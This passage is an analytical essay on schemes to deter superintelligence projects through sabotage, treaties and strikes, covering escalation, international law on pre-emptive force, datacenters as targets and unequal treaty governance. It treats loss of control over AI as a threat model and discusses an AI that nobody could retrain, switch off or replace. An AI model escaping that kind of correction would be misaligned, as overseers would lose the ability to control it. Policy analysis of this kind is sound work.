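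Rendall and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in a crisis, when officials would have to decide quickly using huge amounts of AI-generated data. A third party could add false information of its own. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the danger of miscalculation is greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. In her contribution to the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that faster development could therefore improve stability by shortening that period. Faster development is the opposite of what MAIM is meant to achieve, and the added stability would not be worth it if the main danger were losing control.

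### Sabotage that looks like something else

A government can also misread an attack. Suppose Chinese hackers get into the electricity network that supplies an American datacenter, intending only to interrupt a training run. The same network may also supply a naval base. Investigators who find the intrusion will learn what the hackers could switch off, but not what they planned to. If tension over Taiwan is high, they may well assume the base was the target.

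A government that hacks a rival's project can cite its declared doctrine to explain the attack, but a government preparing for war would offer the same explanation. That explanation would be more believable if the attack stayed well away from anything useful in a war, such as military communications, and if the attacker said clearly what would make it stop. Stating those terms is difficult when the sabotage is meant to be covert.

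The victim of sabotage might also retaliate against the wrong country. MAIM can work without the victim knowing who was responsible, but a victim that wants to retaliate has to choose a target. If Russia sabotaged an American project during a dispute between Washington and Beijing, China would be the obvious suspect.

Rendall and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a state doesn't notice that a rival has compromised its systems and may then enter a confrontation. Since only the attacker knows about the damage, both sides can expect to win, and neither has much reason to give way.

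### Protection against hackers and protection against missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues would leave AI projects open to sabotage so that rivals don't have to resort to missiles, whereas RAND's researchers would harden the projects. In their revised paper, Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", in a passage Clark quotes, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller likewise put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race.

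An invented example shows how both could be right. A cyberattack has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a project, and its expected harm to the attacker is 5, including the risk of escalation. A missile strike is equally likely to work, but its expected harm to the attacker is 40. The attacker therefore prefers the cyberattack, which is worthwhile whenever stopping the project is worth more than about 6.

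Suppose the project now improves its computer security, cutting the chance that hacking succeeds to 10 per cent. An attack is then worthwhile only if stopping the project is worth more than 50, and above that figure missiles are the better choice. The improvement therefore prevents attacks when the stakes are moderate, but replaces hacking with missile strikes when they are high. If the owner also spreads the project over many sites, cutting a missile strike's chance of success to 20 per cent, the attacker goes back to hacking unless the stakes exceed 350.

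The most dangerous project may therefore be one that has excellent computer security but sits in a single place. A project protected against both cyber and physical attack would be safer, but that protection takes years to build. A rival that saw the work might attack before it was finished, and a state that hid the work would appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

### What past attacks show

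The record of sabotage is fairly reassuring about the milder forms of attack. Iran did not go to war over the Stuxnet worm. Clark describes fast16, a program from about five years before Stuxnet that was designed to interfere subtly with certain kinds of scientific work and is very hard to find. A victim of such software might blame its own equipment and so not retaliate.

This evidence is biased, because secret attacks that started no crisis are the most likely to stay secret. Stuxnet was also aimed at a country much weaker than its presumed attackers, the United States and Israel. Neither piece of software stopped its target from rebuilding, so the attackers had to decide what to do next.

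In June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and other targets, and the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within days. By March 2026, the United States and Israel were fighting a much larger war against Iran. The first strikes did not necessarily cause the second war, since the countries had many other quarrels, but the sequence shows that a few quiet weeks after an attack are not enough to judge whether it succeeded as a limited strike.

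During the 2026 war, Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks confirm that military planners now see datacenters as targets, but they are little evidence of whether striking one would start a war, because the war had already started and Iran was not trying to stop a superintelligence.

None of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. The closest recent comparison is probably the fighting of May 2025, when India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan and the two nuclear-armed countries fought for four days before a ceasefire. So an attack on a nuclear power does not always lead to nuclear war, though some of Yudkowsky's critics assumed it would. But India said it was responding to a terrorist attack and was not trying to stop Pakistan from becoming a great power. A state that thought it was losing a superintelligence would have more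 reason to fight.

### Whether the race or the threat is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for these dangers and expect an agreed escalation ladder to reduce them, whereas Mazarr thinks the threats themselves would create much of the danger.

The two views are easier to compare if one separates three probabilities: that a state makes a bid for superintelligence, that a rival then attacks it, and that the attack leads to war. The overall risk is their product. These figures are invented:

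| | Bid | Attack, if there is a bid | War, if there is an attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doctrine or ladder | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| A ladder that deters many bids | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| A ladder that deters few bids | 70% | 40% | 20% | 5.6% |

In both lower rows, the ladder makes each attack much less likely to end in war, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. It also makes attacks more common, because leaders see them as less risky and more acceptable. Whether this makes the world safer depends on how many bids the ladder deters.

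If governments were already drawing up serious plans to disable rivals' AI projects, without any declared doctrine, that would support Hendrycks and Khoja. Mazarr sees little sign of such planning so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and will stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That could change quickly, but for now the apparent lack of planning counts against the idea that unstructured attacks would happen by default.

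Exercises could test the effect of a ladder more directly. Researchers could give many groups of experienced officials the same crisis, with an agreed ladder in only half of the games, and count the attacks and wars. If the ladder reduced wars without increasing attacks much, the case for MAIM would be considerably stronger. The games would have to include false alarms and sabotage by third parties, since a ladder is most likely to fail when the players disagree about what has happened.

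A real incident would be even more informative. Suppose an American training run failed mysteriously and Washington asked Beijing about it through the new incident channel. If China admitted responsibility and talks resulted, that would support the proponents. If Washington instead moved the project to a secret site and attacked a Chinese laboratory in retaliation, Mazarr's view would look much stronger.

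## By what right could a state strike?

Other governments would judge a state that disabled another country's AI project partly by whether it had broken international law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against any state's territory or independence. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* explains the two exceptions: the Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

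The ban on force covers threats as well as attacks, so a declared doctrine could be unlawful even if nobody ever acted on it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that announcing a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the force itself would be unlawful. A state may therefore threaten to bomb a rival's datacenter only if it would be entitled to bomb it.

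### A training run that has hurt nobody

Suppose a company begins a training run that foreign governments fear will produce a superintelligence. Nobody has been harmed, and the company says it wants to cure diseases.

The Security Council may authorize force against anything it considers a threat to peace, even before an attack. Chatham House's *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) argues that a state claiming to use force in the global interest needs the Council's mandate. Preventing human extinction would surely count as such an interest. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council would be very unlikely to authorize action against a project in California or Beijing, though it might against one in North Korea.

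A state that struck without authorization from the UN Security Council would have to claim self-defence. On the strictest reading of the law, that claim would fail because no armed attack has occurred. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, says that pre-emptive strikes always break international law unless the Council has authorized them.

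Many governments and lawyers are more permissive and would let a state strike first if an attack is imminent. They rely on the *Caroline* case, named after an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 for supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Middle East Eye gives a modern version of the test, which requires clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and only a short time for the defender to act.

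A training run does not easily meet the requirement of intention. If the danger is losing control of the AI, its owner doesn't intend to attack anyone. If the danger is that the owner will use the AI to dominate others, the owner hasn't built it yet and may not have decided how to use it.

Force must also be necessary, meaning that peaceful alternatives have failed or are unavailable. That would be hard to show while chip controls, sanctions or inspections remained untried, and harder still if the two countries were due to discuss the problem. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the Omani mediators expected talks to continue the following week, and Just Security treats this as strong evidence that the attack was unnecessary.

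Finally, force must be proportionate to the threat. A strike that disabled one datacenter might pass this test if it had passed the others. Threats to things unrelated to AI, the top rung of the MAIM ladder, almost certainly would not. This is a problem for the proposal if deterrence needs that kind of punishment to work.

A strike would not be unlawful just because it was likely to fail. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, on Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, points out that Poland had a right to defend itself in 1939 even though Germany was certain to win. Tabletop exercises have found that sabotage only slows AI projects, so this finding is a stronger objection to the policy than to its legality.

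### Trying to meet the test of imminence

Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the danger justify pre-emptive action, and the argument from speed has some force. Webster's test dates from a time when a state could usually see an army coming and still fight after the first battle. A state facing a superintelligence might be able to do neither.

But the slower an intelligence recursion is, the more practical a threat to disrupt it becomes, and the harder that threat is to justify as self-defence. If a recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, rivals would have time to negotiate as well as to disrupt it, so they could hardly claim to have had no moment for deliberation. A recursion that took only a week would fit Webster's words much better, but rivals might not notice it until it was over.

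Some lawyers would judge a strike by whether it is the defender's "last window of opportunity" to prevent an attack, rather than by when the attack will come. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), the military lawyer Terry Gill considers this approach for weapons of mass destruction and rejects it because it would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. Gill writes that even a narrow version would require persuasive evidence that the other state could soon launch a serious attack and had taken concrete steps towards one. Training an AI is a step towards a capability, and further evidence, such as orders to use the AI against another country's nuclear forces, would be needed to show that it was a step towards an attack.

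A minority of lawyers think Israel's 2025 strikes did meet the test. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* judges imminence by the whole situation as well as the time remaining. But it too relies on Israeli intelligence that Iran was planning an attack, and a state would seldom have evidence of that kind about a training run.

The middle-power agreement is more direct. It equates the most dangerous AI research with an armed attack, but its members can't make that view law for everyone else. Most lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not exempt themselves from it by treaty. As Gill explains, a new exception would need the support of nearly the whole international community, and the agreement could take effect with far less. A treaty that almost every country had joined, including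 the United States and China, would have a far better claim to have changed the law.

### Osirak and what came after

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israel believed would be used to make nuclear weapons. The raid is probably the closest precedent for a strike on a datacenter, since Israel hit a single facility with conventional bombs before the weapon it feared existed. Yudkowsky cites the raid in support of his proposal, but Scher and colleagues do not include it among their precedents for the use of force.

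A treaty drafter might prefer other examples, because the Security Council condemned the raid twelve days later by 15 votes to none. The Council's voting record shows the United States among the 15. According to Just Security, the American government said that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" did not by itself justify using force. A state that bombed a laboratory because of what its AI might be able to do would be relying on the argument that Washington rejected.

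The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* called Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor a serious threat to the system of international nuclear inspections. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors monitor its nuclear work. Similarly, if a rival bombed AI datacenters that a government had opened to inspectors, other governments would have little reason to let inspectors in.

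The Council also noted that Israel itself had not joined the treaty, and called on it to submit its own nuclear facilities to inspection. This would be an uncomfortable precedent for a state that sabotaged a rival's AI while running a secret project. The Council affirmed every country's right to peaceful nuclear development, said that Iraq deserved compensation, and told Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof". The mention of threats is a problem for anyone who wants to declare a doctrine of striking rival projects, because the declaration could itself count as a threat.

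In later cases, the political reaction to such strikes has weakened more than the legal rule has. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by claiming that Iraq had breached a ceasefire resolution, not by invoking preventive self-defence. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor drew little protest, but Israel and Syria both kept quiet about it, and Gill argues that silence doesn't show that states accept a new rule.

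The 2026 war with Iran went much further. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) counts nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours and says the American justification depended on a doctrine of preventive self-defence that the Charter has never accommodated. In its letter to the Security Council, the United States nevertheless called the threat imminent, arguing that imminence had to be judged in light of decades of Iranian misconduct. It was apparently still unwilling to claim a right to attack without an imminent threat.

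### Will norms adapt?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as governments grasp the danger of superintelligence, norms will adapt and states will find it easier to justify sabotage as self-preservation.

The response to the Iran war offers some support for the idea that governments might overlook the law to prevent a dangerous technology such as superintelligence. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* describes a wide gap between international lawyers, who mostly thought the attack illegal, and Western governments, many of which were mild or supportive. Canada and Australia backed it within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the law but called it justified for global security.

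But much of their tolerance was specific to Iran. The regime had killed thousands of protesters the month before, and for decades it had threatened Israel and supplied weapons to groups that attacked it. A company training a commercial AI in Hangzhou or San Francisco would be far less unpopular. China and Russia condemned the war, and Spain and Italy also rejected its legality. China's position is especially relevant because under MAIM it would be one of the two main targets and one of the two main saboteurs.

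Hendrycks and Khoja also need more than tolerance from bystanders. For MAIM to stay limited, the country whose project was sabotaged must accept the attack as a legitimate warning. Iran did not accept the attacks on it this way, and fired missiles and drones at its neighbours. Norms could still change after a frightening accident with AI. A government that had nearly lost control of its own system might object less if a rival disabled its next one. Until then, the record suggests that states will forgive attacks on weak and disliked countries, which is a much smaller change in norms than MAIM requires.

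### Coercion or self-defence?

RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote the phrase, reply that the critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state bidding for total power is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while the saboteur is trying to preserve some balance.

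The RAND phrase doesn't settle much by itself, because nearly all deterrence is coercive and a state that defends itself alone is acting unilaterally. To show that the threat is wrong, the critics also have to show that the rival is entitled to continue its project.

A strike on a rival's superintelligence project would probably be unlawful under present law. No international rule forbids a state to build a superintelligence, and preserving the balance of power is a traditional motive for preventive war, which the UN Charter does not accept as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states will see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, but MAIM requires them to act earlier, when the rival has only a project that might fail. Hendrycks and colleagues called this "preventive sabotage", and most lawyers consider preventive force unlawful.

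Their argument is also available to both sides. If the United States and China each have a leading project, each can describe its own sabotage as a defence against the other's bid for dominance. To tell the difference, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state has confirmed its hostile intentions if it protects its project heavily and refuses inspections and talks. Refusing to talk is some evidence of hostility, but protection is not, because a state that only wants to be safe from attack would also protect its project, as Mazarr recommends.

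By joining the United Nations, the United States and China already made more or less the promise about bombing that Mazarr wants from them. A new pledge would be useful mainly for covering quieter kinds of sabotage, whose legal status is less clear.

### Datacenters as targets

The law on starting a war is separate from the law on fighting one. A state entitled to defend itself still may not bomb a civilian building, and an aggressor has to obey the same rules as its victim.

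Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these rules to the attacks of March 2026. A datacenter is a civilian object unless its present or future use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. One that processes intelligence or runs software for choosing targets would be a military objective. It would not become one just because its owner has a contract with the armed forces or because it trained a military AI in the past. An attacker in doubt must presume that the datacenter is civilian.

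Under these rules, an ordinary datacenter that helps an army plan tomorrow's raids is a lawful target in a war, but one training a far more dangerous AI for a private company may not be, because the contribution to military action has to be more than speculative. If the fear is that the AI will escape and kill everyone, the datacenter isn't contributing to anybody's military action. An attacker would have a better case against a "Manhattan Project" run by the armed forces, where the military purpose was plain.

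Commentators on the 2026 attacks on datacenters mostly doubted that they were lawful. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the datacenters were very likely purely civilian. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says there is a serious case for attacking a datacenter that materially supports military planning or targeting, but that the public record did not show that the ones Iran hit did so. SMEX holds that datacenters should not count as lawful targets at all. Governments at war have been less cautious. According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two datacenters in Tehran on 5 March, and Iranian news agencies then published a list of dozens of technology sites in the region as suitable targets.

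Many datacenters serve soldiers, hospitals and banks from the same building. Suppose that the armed forces use 5 per cent of the servers in one of them, enough to make the whole building a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must count damage to the other 95 per cent when judging whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, while the United States and Israel hold that it need not. Under both views, the attacker must count harm to people in the building and foreseeable harm to health elsewhere. That includes patients' deaths caused by a hospital losing its records, but not customers losing access to their bank accounts for a day, unless the disruption led to something like severe hunger.

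Building datacenters far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would reduce deaths from the explosion, but a hospital a thousand kilometres away may still depend on a datacenter's servers. The attacker will seldom know which services it hosts. The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem to mark the systems of hospitals and humanitarian groups, and the emblem's developers announced a prototype in July 2026. An emblem could warn a hacker away from a hospital's servers, but it would not protect them from a missile aimed at other machines in the same building. Keeping large training runs in separate buildings would protect those servers better.

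### Does hacking count as force?

A cyberattack sometimes falls under the same rules as a bombing. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study by international lawyers, treats hacking as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Malicious software that set a datacenter on fire would probably qualify. Software that quietly corrupted a training run would be much less certain to qualify, because it would injure nobody and damage no equipment, even if the lost run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

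Hacking that falls short of a use of force can still unlawfully interfere in another state's affairs. Since 2015, UN members have also developed norms against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public, but Hickey and colleagues note that these norms are not binding.

A treaty could make milder kinds of sabotage easier to justify. When a state breaks an international obligation, the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful. Training a superintelligence currently breaks no such obligation. If a country did so after joining a treaty that banned it, other members could argue that hacking to disable the training run was a lawful countermeasure. This argument wouldn't justify an airstrike or settle what members could do to a country that never joined.

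Once a war has begun, a missile strike can be unlawful if the attacker could have hacked the target instead. The Red Cross holds that an attacker must use hacking if it could feasibly disable only the military servers that way and gain the same military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether a loss of function without physical damage counts as harm, so some hackers might claim that they harmed nobody by switching off a city's services. That claim would fail if people became ill or died as a result.

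### When the law and morality disagree

Some uses of force may be excusable even without a clear legal basis. Gill's examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the 2007 strike on Syria. In each case, Gill writes, there was almost no prospect of a negotiated settlement, and the force went no further than the emergency required.

The moral case for a strike begins with the fact that the developers of a superintelligence could be risking the lives of eight billion people who never agreed to it. Their good intentions don't give them the right. A city may stop a man from testing a bomb in his flat even if he believes that it won't go off. The city has police to stop him, but the world relies on a Security Council in which the state behind the project may hold a veto. If the Council can't act, and waiting for an armed attack means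 waiting until nobody can resist, it seems perverse to require the potential victims to wait. *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, the second of Just Security's articles on the 2026 war, makes a similar argument about Israel, which the law required to hold back until a possibly fatal attack was imminent.

On the other side, everyone agrees about what bombs do, while experts disagree deeply about whether a given AI would kill anyone. The attacker would be killing technicians and guards, and perhaps starting a war, on the strength of a disputed forecast. It would also have to grant the same permission to every other government that was sincerely afraid. Suppose that ten governments can each strike on their own judgement, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless project is about to end the world. If their mistakes are independent, the chance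 that at least one of them attacks is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A rule that lets each government follow its own conscience can therefore be dangerous even when every government is careful. This is a good moral reason for a common legal standard, and for having more than one government examine the evidence before anyone attacks.

It is also a reason to judge the proposals differently. A coalition that has stopped its own large training runs, offered inspections and published its evidence can fairly say that nobody should impose this risk on the world. If it then destroyed one remote datacenter with conventional weapons after every other approach had failed, it might come close to the cases Gill thinks excusable. A state that sabotages its rival while racing to build the same thing has a much weaker claim, because it is imposing the risk too. It can still say it fears domination, but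 its rival can say the same.

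## Who would be bound?

Soon after Yudkowsky's article appeared in 2023, critics pointed out that treaties ordinarily bind only the countries that sign them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its members did not bomb them for building nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to bomb datacenters in countries that had never accepted its rules.

Yudkowsky conceded the legal point and agreed that an alliance would be doing something "extraordinary" if it declared that it would strike a non-member country. But he thought a plan that needed every country's signature was impossible. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all would join would be only about 14 per cent. A group of nuclear-armed countries could at least decide to act without the rest.

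He also expected frightened governments to stop a large Russian cluster whether or not a treaty required it. He thought they should say so in advance, even if they were wrong about the danger, because Russia would need to know what they believed. Russia would then know what the alliance meant to do, but would have no new duty to obey it.

### The rule on third states

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state accepts them expressly and in writing. There are two main ways a state can be bound without such acceptance. A treaty rule can become customary law if states generally come to accept it as binding on everyone, and the UN Security Council can impose obligations on all UN members.

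The Council did this to North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that followed, under Resolution 1718, as a precedent for pursuing a country that has left their proposed agreement. The precedent is limited because the Council itself authorized those measures, which were non-military, whereas their draft would let a single member use force without asking the Council.

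The NPT has 191 parties and usually gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers down. Four countries outside it, about 2 per cent of the world's total, have the bomb. That is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues want a stricter rule because they think that one superintelligence, built anywhere, would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The nuclear powers in the NPT promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. Members of the draft agreement would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence projects in non-member countries. They would have to ban work that materially advances towards superintelligence as well, since a developer might build one by accident.

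This explains why members would want to bind outsiders, but not how outsiders would become bound. It also depends on the premise that a single failure would be catastrophic. A government that thought the first superintelligence would be dangerous but survivable might accept a record like the NPT's.

Taiwan offers a gentler model. It is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, which would be very important because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. But this approach works only if the government is willing to cooperate.

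### Whom each proposal constrains

| Proposal | Who has to hold back | Who enforces it | What the enforcers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Every state, company and military | The countries in the moratorium | Their own large training runs |
| MAIM, 2025 | Any state bidding for dominance, and "rogue actors" who must not get advanced chips or models | Any rival capable of sabotage | Only what their own rivals can deter |
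| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Everyone | Any member, with the United States and China governing the coalition | Large training runs and much AI research |
| Middle-power agreement, 2025 | Everyone, but above all the superpowers | The members, acting together | Trade, and a superintelligence that few of them could build |

MAIM doesn't need countries' consent. It rests on a forecast of how states will behave, not a treaty, so no country can escape it by declining to sign. Weaker states could also be enforcers. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because Russia can't otherwise compete. But most countries can neither seriously compete nor carry out effective sabotage, and they would have little say over where the red line was or when others enforced it.

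The draft by Scher and colleagues would burden countries that stayed outside the coalition, even those with no interest in superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, and would need permission from the coalition's technical body to sell them other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in ordinary laptops. The United States and China could each veto that permission. Members do not need a country's consent to stop trading with it, so these restrictions are easier to defend in law than an airstrike, but they would put heavy pressure on small countries to join.

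Some of the rules would apply to people abroad. In an essay on countries outside the agreement, MIRI says that members should forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to an outside country to continue such work would risk arrest. States often apply criminal laws to their own citizens abroad, but arresting a foreigner who had never lived in a member country would be harder to justify. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor China has joined.

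### Would the declaring state bind itself?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* takes the framework to mean that a state limits its own AI development and threatens sabotage to make its rivals do the same. Wildeford and Delaney expect China to be tempted to race instead, while threatening American projects. Making such a threat does not prevent a state from racing, because the threat constrains only the state that receives it.

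Suppose Washington declares that it will disable any foreign project that fully automates AI research. If the ban applies to everyone, American companies have to stop as well, and China can cite the declaration when it sabotages one that doesn't. If the United States is exempt, Washington is claiming a monopoly, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage.

A leading state can therefore make a credible threat without being able to offer a credible assurance. Beijing might fully believe that the Americans would attack, yet see no safety in giving up its project, because the American one would continue. An offer to stop as well would help, especially from the leader, which has more to lose by stopping than a state that is behind. But this would require a large sacrifice from Washington. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead.

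Washington seems unlikely to agree that its companies' datacenters are legitimate targets, although it has accepted intrusive inspections before. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues cite that law as a precedent for regulating private AI companies. However, the same law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and letting rivals disable the country's most valuable industry would be a larger concession than admitting inspectors.

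The United States might still tolerate an attack. In a crisis, perhaps after a covert attack that neither side admitted to, a president could choose not to retaliate without ever accepting that China had been entitled to attack. MAIM could probably function with such grudging restraint. Members of the draft treaty would go further by agreeing in advance not to treat an attack the treaty permits as a provocation.

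Hardware could make self-restraint more believable than a promise would. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would need regular approval from several governments to keep working, so a country that broke away could not use its chips for long. This would bind the United States as tightly as any other country. But like the shut-off switches they also considered, such chips could be abused in an unrelated dispute.

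### Allies, host countries and companies

These proposals mostly treat states as the actors, although companies run the leading American projects. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker but admits that private companies make many of the key decisions, and expects the government would take a more active role if China attacked. A company could therefore cross a red line before the US government had decided to allow it, and China would then be threatening the government over something officials might not have known about.

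The draft treaty makes each state responsible for what happens within its jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. All three governments would have to stop their part of the work.

Suppose an American company trains a dangerous model at a datacenter in the United Arab Emirates. The site is Emirati territory even though its owner is American, so a missile strike on it would be an attack on the Emirates. NATO's promise of mutual defence would cover a datacenter in Norway but not one in the Emirates. A rival might therefore find it much safer to strike the Emirates than Texas, and the Emirates would suffer the consequences of an American project.

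Whose project this is depends on what the rival fears. If it fears domination, the project belongs to whoever will control the finished AI. That is probably the company, and through it Washington, since the company could copy the model to the United States as soon as training ended. If the rival fears humans losing control of the AI, what matters is who can stop the training run. The government in Abu Dhabi could do that by cutting off the power, so the rival would do better to talk to that government first, which has a strong reason to listen if the alternative is an airstrike.

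If both governments had joined the draft treaty, both would have to stop the run. If only the United States had joined, it would still have to stop its company from taking part, but the Emirates would not have to shut down the datacenter. Under MAIM, a saboteur does not have to settle who is responsible before attacking, which makes sabotage simpler but increases the danger to the host.

Hosting also has benefits. An essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, advises countries like Britain, Japan and South Korea to build secure datacenters with leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their best models. It argues that this would also help the companies resist pressure from the American government. A country that followed this advice would gain some influence over a leading project but might become a target as a result.

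### Trusting a patron

Countries that can't stop the superpowers may have to trust one of them, a gamble that Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI and then respects its ally's sovereignty.

Suppose that the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control if it wins, and a 70 per cent chance of then keeping its word. The wager pays off only about a third of the time:

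$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34$$

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better promises would be of limited help. Even if the patron were certain to keep its word, the ally's chance would be 48 per cent.

Forethought recommends that middle powers help the United States beat China and use their importance to the chip supply to secure a share of the benefits. To have any bargaining power, they would in practice need to be credibly willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American datacenters if Washington cut off their access to AI. America's own allies would then be threatening its AI projects, though to enforce a bargain rather than to prevent a superintelligence.

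If that failed, they could ask the United States to build a superintelligence that would refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought's optimistic view is that Americans would give up little, because they could still become as rich as they liked. But the promise would bind the United States only if it couldn't retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or bomb its datacenters. Forethought acknowledges that this might seem insane to the United States, and that other countries would find it very hard to verify. The proposal is also wrong for anyone who fears losing control of AI, because it relies on a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

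The middle-power agreement would address both that fear and the fear of a broken promise, but its members would have to confront the superpowers while still having enough economic power to influence them.

### Is a two-tier order fair?

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans superintelligence for everyone, including the United States and China. In that respect it is fairer than the NPT, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and commits them only to negotiating towards disarmament.

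The inequality is in who governs the agreement. Medium-sized training runs in any member country would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The two governments could interview other countries' researchers and place auditors in those countries' companies, and they would receive everything the technical body learned. They could also amend the agreement alone. Other members could recommend changes, but an amendment would bind everyone as soon as the Executive Council agreed on it, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the members that ratify it.

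A country could therefore join one agreement and later be bound by a very different one. If it objected, it could leave, but only after giving up its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. The agreement has no end date. The United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's population, would not have to let anyone else onto the council.

The usual reply is that a danger to everyone justifies unequal rules, because no country has a right to risk the lives of all the others, and a slow or divided coalition might fail to stop one that did. Scher and colleagues add that the two countries' lead in AI would give them an outsized say anyway, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to approve changes. One online defender of Yudkowsky's plan went further, suggesting that the five permanent members of the Security Council could be understanding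 with one another but much less patient with everyone else.

The danger justifies a strict rule for every country, but it is a poor argument for treating the strongest countries more leniently. An illegal training run threatens people in other countries equally whether it happens in Kenya or California, and it is much more likely to happen in California. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, such as military datacenters, and they recognize that other members might find this unfair. The countries with the most military datacenters are also best able to hide a dangerous project.

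The draft offers smaller countries some benefits in return, though members outside the council would not get a vote. The council's members would pay the regular budget, other members could use AI chips under supervision, and all members could attend a conference every three years to review the agreement. MIRI also wants richer members to help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

The need for speed is a weaker defence of this arrangement than it looks, because the director of the technical body would already have emergency powers. The coalition could respond to a sudden danger just as quickly if permanent amendments had to wait for a vote of all the members. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms. That is a serious practical objection, but it concerns their bargaining power rather than the danger to everyone else.
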